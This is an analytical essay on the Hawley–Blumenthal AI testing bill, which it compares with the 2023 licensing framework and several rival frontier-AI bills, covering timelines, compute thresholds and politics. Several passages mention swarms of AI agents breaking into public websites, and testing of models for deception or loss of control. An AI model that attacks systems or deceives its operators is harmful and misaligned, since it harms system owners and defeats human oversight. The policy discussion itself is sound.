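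A company could reply that a developer is "in compliance" on every day it cooperates with the seven-year program, whether or not a particular test has ended. This is the better reading of the bill. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, so judges would decide the question for themselves. But a court case takes time, and if the company lost, it would face a penalty of at least $1 million for each day of violation. It might wait for the test report even if its lawyers expected to win.

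The difference could be large. Suppose a developer joins the program on June 1, supplies everything the Department requests by June 10, and plans to release its model on July 1. The testers finish on July 31. If cooperation is enough, the developer meets the requirement by June 10 and can release on schedule. If participation lasts until testing ends, it must wait until July 31, 30 days later than planned.

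Without a deadline for the report, that second figure has no upper limit. Reason quotes Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". That description is wrong about the Department's formal powers, but it would be closer to the truth if officials could delay a release by keeping a test open or requesting more files.

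Coyle (2025), in *Review*, makes a more careful version of this criticism. He accepts that the bill would not let the Department regulate developers, but thinks that compulsory disclosure backed by a fine amounts to a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly become more active. He also objects that nothing in the bill forbids the Department from regulating. That objection is weaker, because a federal agency needs authority from Congress to regulate. His prediction is still plausible, because the bill requires the Department to draft a yearly case for further regulation.

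### When the duties begin and end

The bill's ban on deployment would take effect on enactment, but the program might not exist for another 90 days, or longer if the Department missed its deadline. On a literal reading, no developer could participate in the program during that time, so none could release a covered model unless the Department opened the program early.

A court would probably avoid this result. It could hold that a developer complies with the duty to participate while there is no program to participate in, or that the duty begins only when the program does. Either ruling would let releases continue, though a cautious company might still hold a model back. The bill also has no exemption for existing systems. If continuing to provide access to a covered model counts as deployment, a company with one already on the market could face a minimum fine of $90 million after 90 days.

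Senator Marsha Blackburn's version shows how easily Congress could fix this. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, became a cosponsor of the bill in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). The same month, she included the testing program in a much longer discussion draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The draft repeats the bill's wording on the 360-day plan and the seven-year limit. But her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* adds that the act would take effect 180 days after enactment unless a provision set another date, so the ban would begin about 90 days after the program's deadline.

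The bill's sunset clause would end the program after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the ban in section 4 has no expiry date. Read literally, the ban would still forbid releases by developers who had not joined the program, even though it no longer existed. A judge would probably find that the duties had ended with the program, but stating this in the law would be safer.

The bill is less clear about when the duties begin for a model still in training. Covered developers include someone "taking steps to initiate a training run" of an advanced system, which suggests that the duties could apply before training starts. But the bill defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and no such system exists until the run has passed that number.

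Suppose a developer plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. If the chips average 40 percent of full speed, the run lasts about 87 days and passes the threshold after about 29. If the past tense controls, the developer has no duties until the run passes the threshold. If the phrase about initiating a run controls, the developer may have to participate from the start of the run, or even while preparing for it.

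Both readings have some support. Courts try to give every phrase in a law some effect, and the words about initiating a run would do little if duties began only after a run crossed the threshold. But a company can cancel a run or stop it early, and it seems wrong to treat a planned system as one that was trained. The phrase might also be meant only to clarify that the company running the computation is a developer, along with the people who design and code the system.

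Even the earlier starting point would not give the Department a veto over training, because Section 4(b) bans only deployment. A developer could begin its training run while the Department was considering its materials, provided that it was participating as the program required. A developer that refused to participate could face daily fines during training.

### What supporters and critics made of the drafting

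MIRI's post is the most enthusiastic about the text and finds only "a handful of small issues". Besides the gaps on training and internal use, MIRI wanted the permanent plan to cover how the United States could ensure that other countries were also preventing or managing the development of superintelligence. It valued the bill partly as a precedent for "imposing costs, even small ones" on AI development when necessary. Few other supporters said this so directly. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* quotes Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praising a serious attempt at "transparency, accountability, and guardrails". The group described the bill both as requiring developers to submit systems for testing and as requiring them to submit information. The word "participate" in the bill is ambiguous in the same way.

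The bill defines an adverse AI incident in detail but does not require developers to report incidents after release. The Department could request information about an incident, but only if it already knew that the incident had occurred. The 2023 framework made incident reporting a condition of a license. Biometric Update identifies the gap in the 2025 bill and cites Daniel Ho of Stanford University, who has argued that testing before deployment is important but "not enough" and that lawmakers should add reporting of adverse events. Ho was making a general point, not reviewing this bill, but it applies here.

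Critics have focused on the materials developers would have to hand over. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) is about Blackburn's draft, but its objections to the testing program apply equally to the 2025 bill. The think tank points out that a model's weights can represent billions of dollars of research yet fit on a thumb drive, and that giving the government a copy creates another place to steal them from. It counts 159 successful intrusions into the Department's computers between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence broke into the Department's business networks in the SolarWinds attack of 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a Kansas City site that makes most of the non-nuclear parts for American nuclear weapons.

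This is a strong objection to the bill as written, which sets no security standard for the materials the Department receives, but it is not a decisive objection to government testing. Congress could have officials test a model on the developer's premises, or require them to show that they need the weights before taking a copy. The current wording allows the Department to do either but doesn't require it.

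Coyle also warns that no language in the bill would stop the Department from sharing what it receives, either by choice or under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records. That act already exempts trade secrets and properly classified information, so a rival could not simply request a competitor's weights. Specific protection in the bill would still be useful, because developers might otherwise argue for months over which documents were trade secrets before handing them over.

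Coyle and the Foundation for American Innovation both note that the program comes with no new funding, another common complaint. The senators implicitly concede this point in the bill, which asks the Secretary to suggest whether more funding is necessary, but only after almost a year. A shortage of testers would hardly affect release dates if developers only had to supply materials, but it could affect them a great deal if developers had to wait for a report.

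The foundation also asks why the Department should build a second testing body when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, already tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It would rather fund CAISI and keep testing voluntary. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, viewed Blackburn's draft more favorably. In *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), published by Senator Blackburn's office, he called the draft's provisions on model evaluation and accountability a strong starting point for negotiation and said he looked forward to strengthening them.

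The Free State Foundation thinks the costs of Blackburn's draft would fall hardest on start-ups. The 10^26 threshold would keep most start-ups out of the testing program itself, since few small companies can pay for a training run of that size. But it would not protect a small company that substantially modifies somebody else's covered model.

### How the two texts compare

The bill is far more specific than the one-page framework that Senator Blumenthal's office published in 2023, especially about which systems it covers and the penalties for violations.

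| | 2023 framework | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Developing "sophisticated" general-purpose models, with GPT-4 as the example, or models for high-risk uses | Developing, owning or substantially modifying a system trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Body | A new independent oversight body | A new program inside the Department of Energy |
| Timing | No deadlines for setting up the body or deciding on a license | Program due in 90 days and plan in 360; program ends after seven years; no deadline for test reports and no delayed start for the ban |
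| Standard | Registration, plus programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting | Participation in the program and materials on request; no passing result |
| Penalty | None named for developing a model without a license; liability for harms | At least $1 million per day for violating the duties or the ban |
| Coverage of training | No mention of training runs, though a license to develop models could cover them | No ban on training; duties may begin when a developer takes steps to start a run |

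## Why did the senators move from a license to a testing program, and what has Congress done since?

Hawley and Blumenthal appear to have postponed the license rather than given it up. Their 2025 bill would start with testing and have the Energy Department recommend licensing requirements to Congress afterwards. Neither senator mentioned the earlier license when announcing the bill, so any explanation of the change is partly inference. By then President Biden's reporting rule had ended, Republicans had taken control of the White House and the Senate, and Sam Altman had turned against government approval of new models. Congress has not voted on the bill, and several newer proposals would go further by letting the government block a model's release.

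### From the framework to the bill

President Joe Biden issued the first federal rule for frontier models in an executive order on October 30, 2023, about seven weeks after the senators published their framework. The order required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they were training or planning to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, how they protected the weights, and what their safety tests had found. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model.

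The order included a numerical threshold, which the framework lacked. Hawley and Blumenthal used the same number in their 2025 bill, along with the same phrase, "integer or floating-point operations". They may have taken it from the order or from one of the state bills that used it by then. Biden had also directed the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether AI models could contribute to nuclear, biological and other threats, which may be one reason the senators chose that department for their testing program.

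President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. The 2025 bill would bring back a federal duty to share information about the largest models, but in a law that a new president could not revoke alone.

Meanwhile, other senators still supported licensing. In April 2024 Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of the hardware, development and deployment of frontier models, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Sen. Reed's office. Their framework addressed only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and only from models more advanced than any that then existed. GPT-4, Hawley and Blumenthal's example, would have been exempt. But for the models it did cover, the 2024 framework was stricter and clearer than the 2023 one. Developers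 would have had to notify an oversight body before starting a training run and obtain a license to release each model. So a year before the 2025 bill, two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent explicitly supported model-by-model approval, which the 2023 framework had only implied.

Industry opinion moved the other way. In May 2023, Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable systems and tests that a model must pass before release. On May 8, 2025, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership. The two positions are hard to reconcile. Altman had said in 2023 that existing models needed no license, so he could have argued in 2025 that models were still below his threshold. Instead, he objected to requiring prior approval at all.

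OpenAI has since become more open to legislation. In the fall of 2026, a spokesperson said the company looked forward to working with Hawley on a law that "materially raises the safety bar". In December, Hashim and colleagues reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Such standards could be anything from a voluntary code to a license.

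The change of government probably influenced the design of the 2025 bill more than Altman did. Hawley, now in the majority and the lead sponsor, needed votes from Republicans who mostly wanted fewer regulators. A temporary testing program in an existing department is easier to defend to them than a new independent agency that could stop a company from operating. Industry opposition may also have influenced those Republicans, but it is a weaker explanation for Hawley, who regularly attacks the large technology companies. These explanations are inferences from timing and political incentives.

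### What the senators have said about testing

The best documented reason for starting with tests is in the bill itself. In the version on the U.S. Congress website, the sponsors ask Congress to declare that the country needs a testing program "to generate data-driven options for managing emerging risks". They want later regulatory decisions to rest on "empirical testing". This fits Dario Amodei's July 2023 warning to them that a regulator's approval would mean little if nobody could measure the risks. The 2023 framework set no standard for granting a license, and results from a testing program could help Congress write one.

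One reasonable objection to this order is that a licensing body could have collected the same evidence while issuing licenses, since the framework already required companies to test their models. Starting with a study also means that companies could keep releasing new models for nearly a year before Congress has a recommendation to consider. The senators evidently thought this was acceptable in 2025, or at least the most they could get.

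The senators' public statements stressed the lack of testing. Senator Hawley's office quoted Blumenthal as saying that AI companies had "rushed to market" with unsafe products, often without basic testing. Blumenthal wanted a federal body to examine models for threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties, and to inform the public.

The two senators have also pursued other parts of the framework separately. In July 2025 they introduced a bill on consumers' data rights and the use of copyrighted works to train AI. In September 2026 Hawley announced a bill on legal liability. They appear to have broken the one-page plan into smaller bills, with the testing program replacing the license.

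Hawley gave a more practical reason for the program in September 2026. By then, the Trump administration was reviewing some models before release under a voluntary arrangement. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Hawley was glad the administration was doing some of this informally, and wanted "a little more process around it" so that it would continue. This explains why he still wanted the bill a year later, but not the choice he made in 2025, before those reviews began.

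### A year in the Commerce Committee

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. The committee's chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, largely controls which bills it takes up, and he has been working on a different AI bill. Neither Hawley nor Blumenthal is on the committee. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page on a bill-tracking site, lists only one of the committee's 28 members as a cosponsor. As of June 2026, it shows no action after the referral.

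Interest in the bill revived in September 2026, when several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Hawley and Blumenthal then wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. In the passages Solender quotes, they say that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and cite recent incidents in which swarms of AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) had broken into public websites and systems.

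Those incidents are a good argument for government testing, because the Energy Department's testers would look for loss of control, among other risks. But they also support stronger measures than the senators proposed. If testers found that a model was likely to hack other systems, the bill would give them no clear power to stop its release. It also would not require a developer to report an attack by its agents.

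At a subcommittee hearing on September 30, Blumenthal again urged his colleagues to support the bill, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). One witness, Marius Hobbhahn, wanted more than the bill offers. He runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and he recommended mandatory evaluations during development and internal use, with the evaluators embedded in the process. The Republicans on the panel, apart from Hawley, mostly talked about staying ahead of China.

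By early December there was no sign that the bill had left the committee. On December 4, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress, not including the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

### Opposition from Trump and Johnson

Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. He objected more to a role for Congress than to government control. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported his view that he alone should have the authority to regulate AI.

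House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that AI companies could police themselves and slow down if they wished. He ruled out a moratorium on development because the United States would lose its lead over China. The 2025 bill would not stop anyone from training a model, so that objection does not really apply to it. Johnson also conceded that Congress "may need to do something", but he let the House leave for a recess of about six weeks without acting.

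Other leaders were more open to a law. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, thought guardrails for frontier models made sense if Congress used a "light touch". Hakeem Jeffries, the House minority leader, called for slowing the pace of AI development, a goal that neither Hawley nor Blumenthal had given for their bill.

On September 29 Trump and Johnson met AI executives in private, and the White House announced that the executives had signed a commitment to certain safety values. Under it, each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely and should put in place "layers of controls and audits". Trump called the accord "morally binding", which presumably means nobody can enforce it in court. Senator Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, said the next day that voluntary commitments would not be enough. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task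 force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

Republicans in Congress could have defied Trump, but they didn't agree among themselves or with Democrats on what to pass. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Senator John Kennedy as saying that an AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterm elections and likely also in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiations between Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar had stalled. Cruz said his committee could not act on their bill before the lame-duck session because the two parties had not agreed on it.

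### What happens in January 2027

The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then expires, and S. 2938 has passed neither. Its sponsors can introduce the same text in the new Congress, but it will get a new number and go through committee again. A bill introduced late in a Congress has little time to pass. Romney introduced a bill based on his group's framework in December 2024, and it expired about two weeks later.

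Hawley and Blumenthal's remaining chance in 2026 is to attach their program to a larger bill that Congress has to pass. If they have to reintroduce their own bill, they will need to redraft little, because every deadline in it runs from the date of enactment.

Democrats will take control of Congress in January, putting Blumenthal in the majority and Hawley in the minority, as they were in 2023. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, would be in line to lead it. In September she called for strong federal standards and independent testing. In October she released her own principles for legislation, as Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported.

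A vote on some kind of testing bill therefore seems more likely in 2027. Whether it would become law is much less certain, since Trump could veto it and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Cantwell may also prefer to write her own bill or back one of the newer ones.

### What the rival bills would add

One rival proposal, Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, copies the Energy Department program. According to MeriTalk, Blackburn would also write CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, into law, so the government could have two bodies testing the same models. MeriTalk describes no provision for dividing the work between them. Her draft would also override state AI laws, and other bills have lost Democratic support over such provisions.

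Most of the other proposals rely on the Commerce Department and would let the government stop a dangerous model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on the draft that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating but had not published. Hashim and colleagues compare three other proposals that members of Congress introduced or revised in the fall. The proposals differ mainly in who would test the models and what the government could do about a bad result.

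| Proposal | Who would test | Government power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 bill (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Energy Department | Ban on developers that do not take part; no stated power to reject a model |
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | Undecided in September 2026 | Could block certain unsafe models; companies could go to court |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | Could block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
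| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | Must approve an advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies | Could block models that seem unacceptably dangerous, and issue emergency orders to halt |

The Senate draft would also create a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. If the government blocked a model, the company could challenge the decision in federal court. That would protect companies from arbitrary refusals, but it might not get a model released quickly, because a lawsuit can last longer than a model stays at the frontier. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts to test their models, which is close to what Hawley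 and Blumenthal want.

### Outside audits in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would bring back licensing, but the Commerce Department would license independent verification organizations instead of developers. These organizations would assess how the biggest developers manage catastrophic risk.

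The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also sets a standard for verifiers to apply, which the 2025 bill lacks. Precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Gary Marcus suggested a similar comparison of benefits and harms to Blumenthal's subcommittee in 2023. A verifier could lose its license if models it approved turned out not to meet the standard, so it has a reason to be strict.

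The duties increase with a developer's size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A large developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It would have to publish its safety procedures and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows them. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. The assessments by licensed verifiers would apply to very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. These tiers would leave out many small companies, which the 2025 bill could cover if they substantially modified someone else's large model.

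Obernolte and Trahan's draft is clearer than the 2025 bill on several points:

- The 10^26 threshold counts later training as well as the original run.
- Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate a model does not count as deployment, so a company could hire private testers before launch without breaking the law.
- Developers must explain how they decide whether to use a model internally, as well as whether to release it.

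The Commerce Department could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it, even if better algorithms let companies build dangerous models with less computation. Under the 2025 bill, by contrast, the Energy Department would need Congress to approve any new definition.

A yearly audit would rarely delay a particular release, because it covers the developer's procedures and need not happen before each launch. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July text, describes the bill as still a "visibility bill at heart", though backed by emergency powers. The original version would also have barred states from regulating AI development for three years, which made it unpopular with some Democrats and safety advocates.

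Trahan's November revision would no longer override stronger state laws and, according to Hashim and colleagues, would let the government block dangerous models. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan said they were still talking. She may have gained support among Democrats but lost her Republican partner.

### Review periods, licenses and limits on pace

The 2025 bill sets no fixed period for review before release, so a company could not work out from it when to hand over its model. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed such a period. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before their release. A developer that finished its model 30 days before the planned launch would have to delay the launch by 15 days, while one that gave the board access two months ahead might not have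 to wait at all.

On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026). His objection blocked the shortcut but did not settle whether the bill could win an ordinary vote.

Sen. Warner had already proposed mandatory testing that summer in a broader plan from his office, *A Framework for America's AI Future*. The plan would put the National Security Agency in charge of testing frontier models before release, and it called for a public registry of them. Warner argued that the government needs to know a model's capabilities before the public gets it, because some models can find and exploit serious software flaws faster than people can. The plan's registry and public incident database resemble parts of the 2023 framework, although companies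 would report incidents only voluntarily.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to reviving the license. It would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which is stricter than the company license that the 2023 framework's wording suggests. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as formalizing the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, its practical effect would be to write the rules into law, making them harder for the White House to change.

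The SAFE AI Act draft, by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the only one of these proposals written partly to control how fast AI develops. (Warner's plan includes an unrelated SAFE AI Act about sexual abuse images.) Under the draft, CAISI could make developers set and keep to limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they put into building them. It could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Such limits could slow a company even if it never released another model. The 2025 bill has nothing comparable, since its only ban applies at release.

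The draft would place government evaluators inside the companies, which could reduce waiting because they could test a model during development. But the developer would then have to meet the government's safety standards, and a model that failed could be delayed indefinitely. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain the power to issue emergency halting orders, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to take effect. Hashim and colleagues consider this 18-month delay the draft's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing.

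### Shutdown orders and liability

Some members of Congress would rather act after a model is in use. A bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require powerful models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Kennedy's version would let the companies control the switch. Neither proposal requires a wait before release, but Lieu and Moran's could take a model away from its users at short notice. A shutdown order would do little to stop a model whose weights were already on other people's computers.

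Hawley's liability bill covers another part of the 2023 framework. He wants to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and to clarify that criminal hacking laws apply when someone uses an agent to commit a crime. At the September 30 hearing, he compared AI agents to any other product whose maker is responsible for the harm it causes. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, went further and recommended strict liability, under which developers would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. He also warned that hacking laws can be hard to apply to AI because prosecutors often have to prove intent.

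Liability imposes no waiting period, but it could still affect release dates. A company that expects to pay damages for an agent's attacks has a reason to test the agent for longer, and this incentive does not require a new agency. Hawley had already said in May 2023, before he backed the license, that he preferred letting people sue AI companies.

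## When could either plan have taken effect, and which models would it have covered?

If Congress had enacted the 2023 framework in early 2024, a new oversight body could have opened around the start of 2025, but it probably would not have issued licenses until the end of that year. The 2025 bill could have started faster because it relies on an existing department, but it would have missed many leading models. GPT-4, the framework's example, falls well below the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and so do most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. Courts could also have suspended either plan, at least for the companies that sued.

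The enactment dates in this calendar are assumptions, and most of the later dates are estimates. Only the 90-day and 360-day deadlines come from the bill's text.

| | 2023 framework | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed enactment | March 1, 2024 | September 29, 2025, the day of its introduction |
| Fast start | December 28, 2024 | December 28, 2025 (90 days) |
| Slower start | March 1, 2025 | February 9, 2026 |
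| Start after a full rulemaking | October 27, 2025 | May 27, 2026 |
| Plan for permanent oversight due | None | September 24, 2026 (360 days) |

### How long a licensing body takes to open

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is a useful comparison for the framework's oversight body because Congress created it as a new regulator with power over private companies. President Obama signed the law establishing the bureau on July 21, 2010, and it opened exactly a year later. It could not use all its powers over companies other than banks until it got a director in January 2012. At the same pace, if the framework had become law on March 1, 2024, an AI licensing body would have opened on March 1, 2025, and gained its full powers in mid-August.

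The CFPB had advantages that an AI regulator would have lacked. It took over staff and rules from other agencies, and the Federal Reserve funds it, so it did not have to wait for Congress to pass a budget. No federal office was licensing AI developers in 2024, so the AI regulator would have had no experienced licensing staff to take over.

The US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, started a little faster. It signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, 302 days after the Biden administration announced it on November 1, 2023. In November 2024 it published its first pre-release test results, for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Counting 302 days from March 1, 2024 gives the calendar's fast start. But the institute belonged to an existing agency, companies worked with it voluntarily, and it never had to decide who could stay in business. Its pace therefore shows how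 soon a new body could begin talking to developers, but not how soon it could license them.

Before licensing anyone, the body would probably have had to write rules defining a "sophisticated" model and an adequate safety program. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how long this can take. (Scher works at MIRI, which supports the 2025 bill.) The White House budget office can spend up to 90 days reviewing a significant rule before the agency proposes it. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, or as many as 180 for a complex rule. The agency must respond to the comments, and the budget office can take up to another 90 days to review the final version. Two full-length reviews and a 60-day comment period would take 240 days, not counting drafting.

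If the body had begun this process when it opened in March 2025, it could have had rules by October 27. It could then have started reviewing applications and might have issued the first licenses around the end of the year. Mark and Scher write that creating a new agency "could take years". That seems too long for opening an agency, but about right for getting it to the point of making decisions.

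Congress could have saved time by putting the definitions in the law itself. Opening the new body earlier would also have saved time, because independent agencies did not have to send their rules to the White House for review until President Trump ordered them to in February 2025. A body that took as long to open as the CFPB did would have opened a few weeks after that order.

The AI regulator would also have opened under a president who opposed AI regulation. In February 2025 the Trump administration told the CFPB's staff to stop most of their work, and it could have treated an AI regulator the same way. The licensing law would still have been in force, but there might have been nobody to grant a license. Officials would more likely have ignored the requirement than used it to stop every developer.

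### Could the Energy Department have been ready in 90 days?

The Department of Energy had a better starting position than a new agency would have had. It runs 17 national laboratories, which have some of the world's fastest computers and facilities for classified work on nuclear weapons. In 2024, its nuclear security agency began testing Anthropic's models for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on a secure supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

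But a model's nuclear knowledge is a small part of what the bill would have the Department of Energy test. The department's laboratories would also have needed people who could judge whether a model was deceiving its operators or might escape their control. Most of the government's experience with such tests was at CAISI, in the Commerce Department. Classified testing would have added another problem, because a developer's engineers might have needed security clearances, which often take several months, before they could discuss the results.

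The bill included no new funding, so the Department would have had to move money from other work, and Congress limits how much an agency can move without permission.

The federal government shutdown would also have slowed the Department's work. It began on October 1, two days after the assumed enactment, and lasted until November 12. The nuclear security agency sent about 1,400 employees home. The bill's deadline would have stayed at December 28, but the Department would have lost 43 of its 90 days. Adding those days back makes February 9, 2026, a more realistic date for a program that could do some testing.

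The Department could have opened a minimal program on time by publishing an enrollment form, naming an official to receive documents and asking its laboratories to begin testing later. If a developer complies by cooperating, as the bill's wording suggests, that would have been enough to let releases continue.

The Department might instead have wanted a binding rule on what it means to "participate". A 240-day rulemaking that began on the day of enactment would have ended on May 27, 2026, only 120 days before the plan for permanent oversight was due. The process can be shortened. Mark and Scher note that Congress can exempt a rule from White House review by setting a deadline too short for that review, and the bill's 90-day deadline may be short enough. An agency can also skip public comment for "good cause" or when a rule concerns military functions. A federal appeals court accepted the good-cause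 argument for a 2003 rule on revoking pilots' licenses for security reasons, which was issued more than a year after the September 11 attacks.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 all came out between the assumed enactment and December 28, 2025, so they would have been released before the program opened. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, the Department would probably have been testing models but might not yet have had a binding rule.

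### GPT-4 and the 10^26 threshold

OpenAI has never published how much computation it used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP from what is known about the hardware and the length of the training run. It calls this a low-precision estimate, but the true figure would have to be almost five times as high to reach the 2025 bill's threshold. So the bill would not cover GPT-4, the only model that Blumenthal and Hawley named in 2023.

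The figures below are Epoch AI's, and "high", "low" and "speculative" are its own ratings of their precision.

| Model | Release | Estimated training FLOP | Precision | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low | No |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 4, 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Low | No |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Low | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 23, 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | High | No |
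| Grok-3 | February 17, 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low | Probably not |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Possibly |

Some of these estimates could be badly wrong. When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI estimates the figure from the model's test scores. When it tested this method on models with known figures, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. For Claude Opus 4, it gives a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, with the threshold in the middle. It gives no figure for several other leading models of the period, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its list ends in mid-2025.

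Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is therefore the only model on the list that clearly exceeds the threshold, and xAI released it seven months before the bill was introduced. There is no reliable public figure for any of the models released after the assumed enactment date.

The framework would have covered all seven models if "sophisticated" meant roughly as capable as GPT-4. A threshold set at GPT-4's estimated computation would have exempted Claude 3 Opus, even though Anthropic reported that it beat GPT-4 on most common tests. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the first four models before any licensing body could have opened. Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 came out in the two weeks before March 1, 2025, so whether the body would have opened by then depends on which agency's pace one assumes. Only Claude Opus 4 came out after both possible opening dates, and it too would have come out before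 the body finished its rules.

### Why the bill might miss the best models of 2026

For years, critics of a fixed threshold usually complained that it would cover too many models. Epoch AI had predicted that the largest models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 if training computation kept growing fourfold each year, and Grok-3 did so only a few weeks later than predicted. In a separate forecast, Epoch AI warned that regulators would have to either keep raising a fixed threshold or deal with a large number of models above it.

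On December 4, 2026, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said the company had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected AI's growing role in research to speed up progress further. He warned that a rule based only on a 10^26 FLOP threshold could miss highly capable models.

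It is unclear whether the bill counts training that follows a model's main run, but most of these models would be exempt even if it does. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, notes that Anthropic's figures already include this later training.

Anthropic did not say which models were above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, guessed that the exempt models probably include Claude Opus 4.5 through 4.8, while Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 may have exceeded it. If he is right, the bill would have covered Anthropic's most powerful models of 2026 but not several that many customers relied on. Nesov is an outsider, and he had to revise his earlier estimates after Anthropic's announcement.

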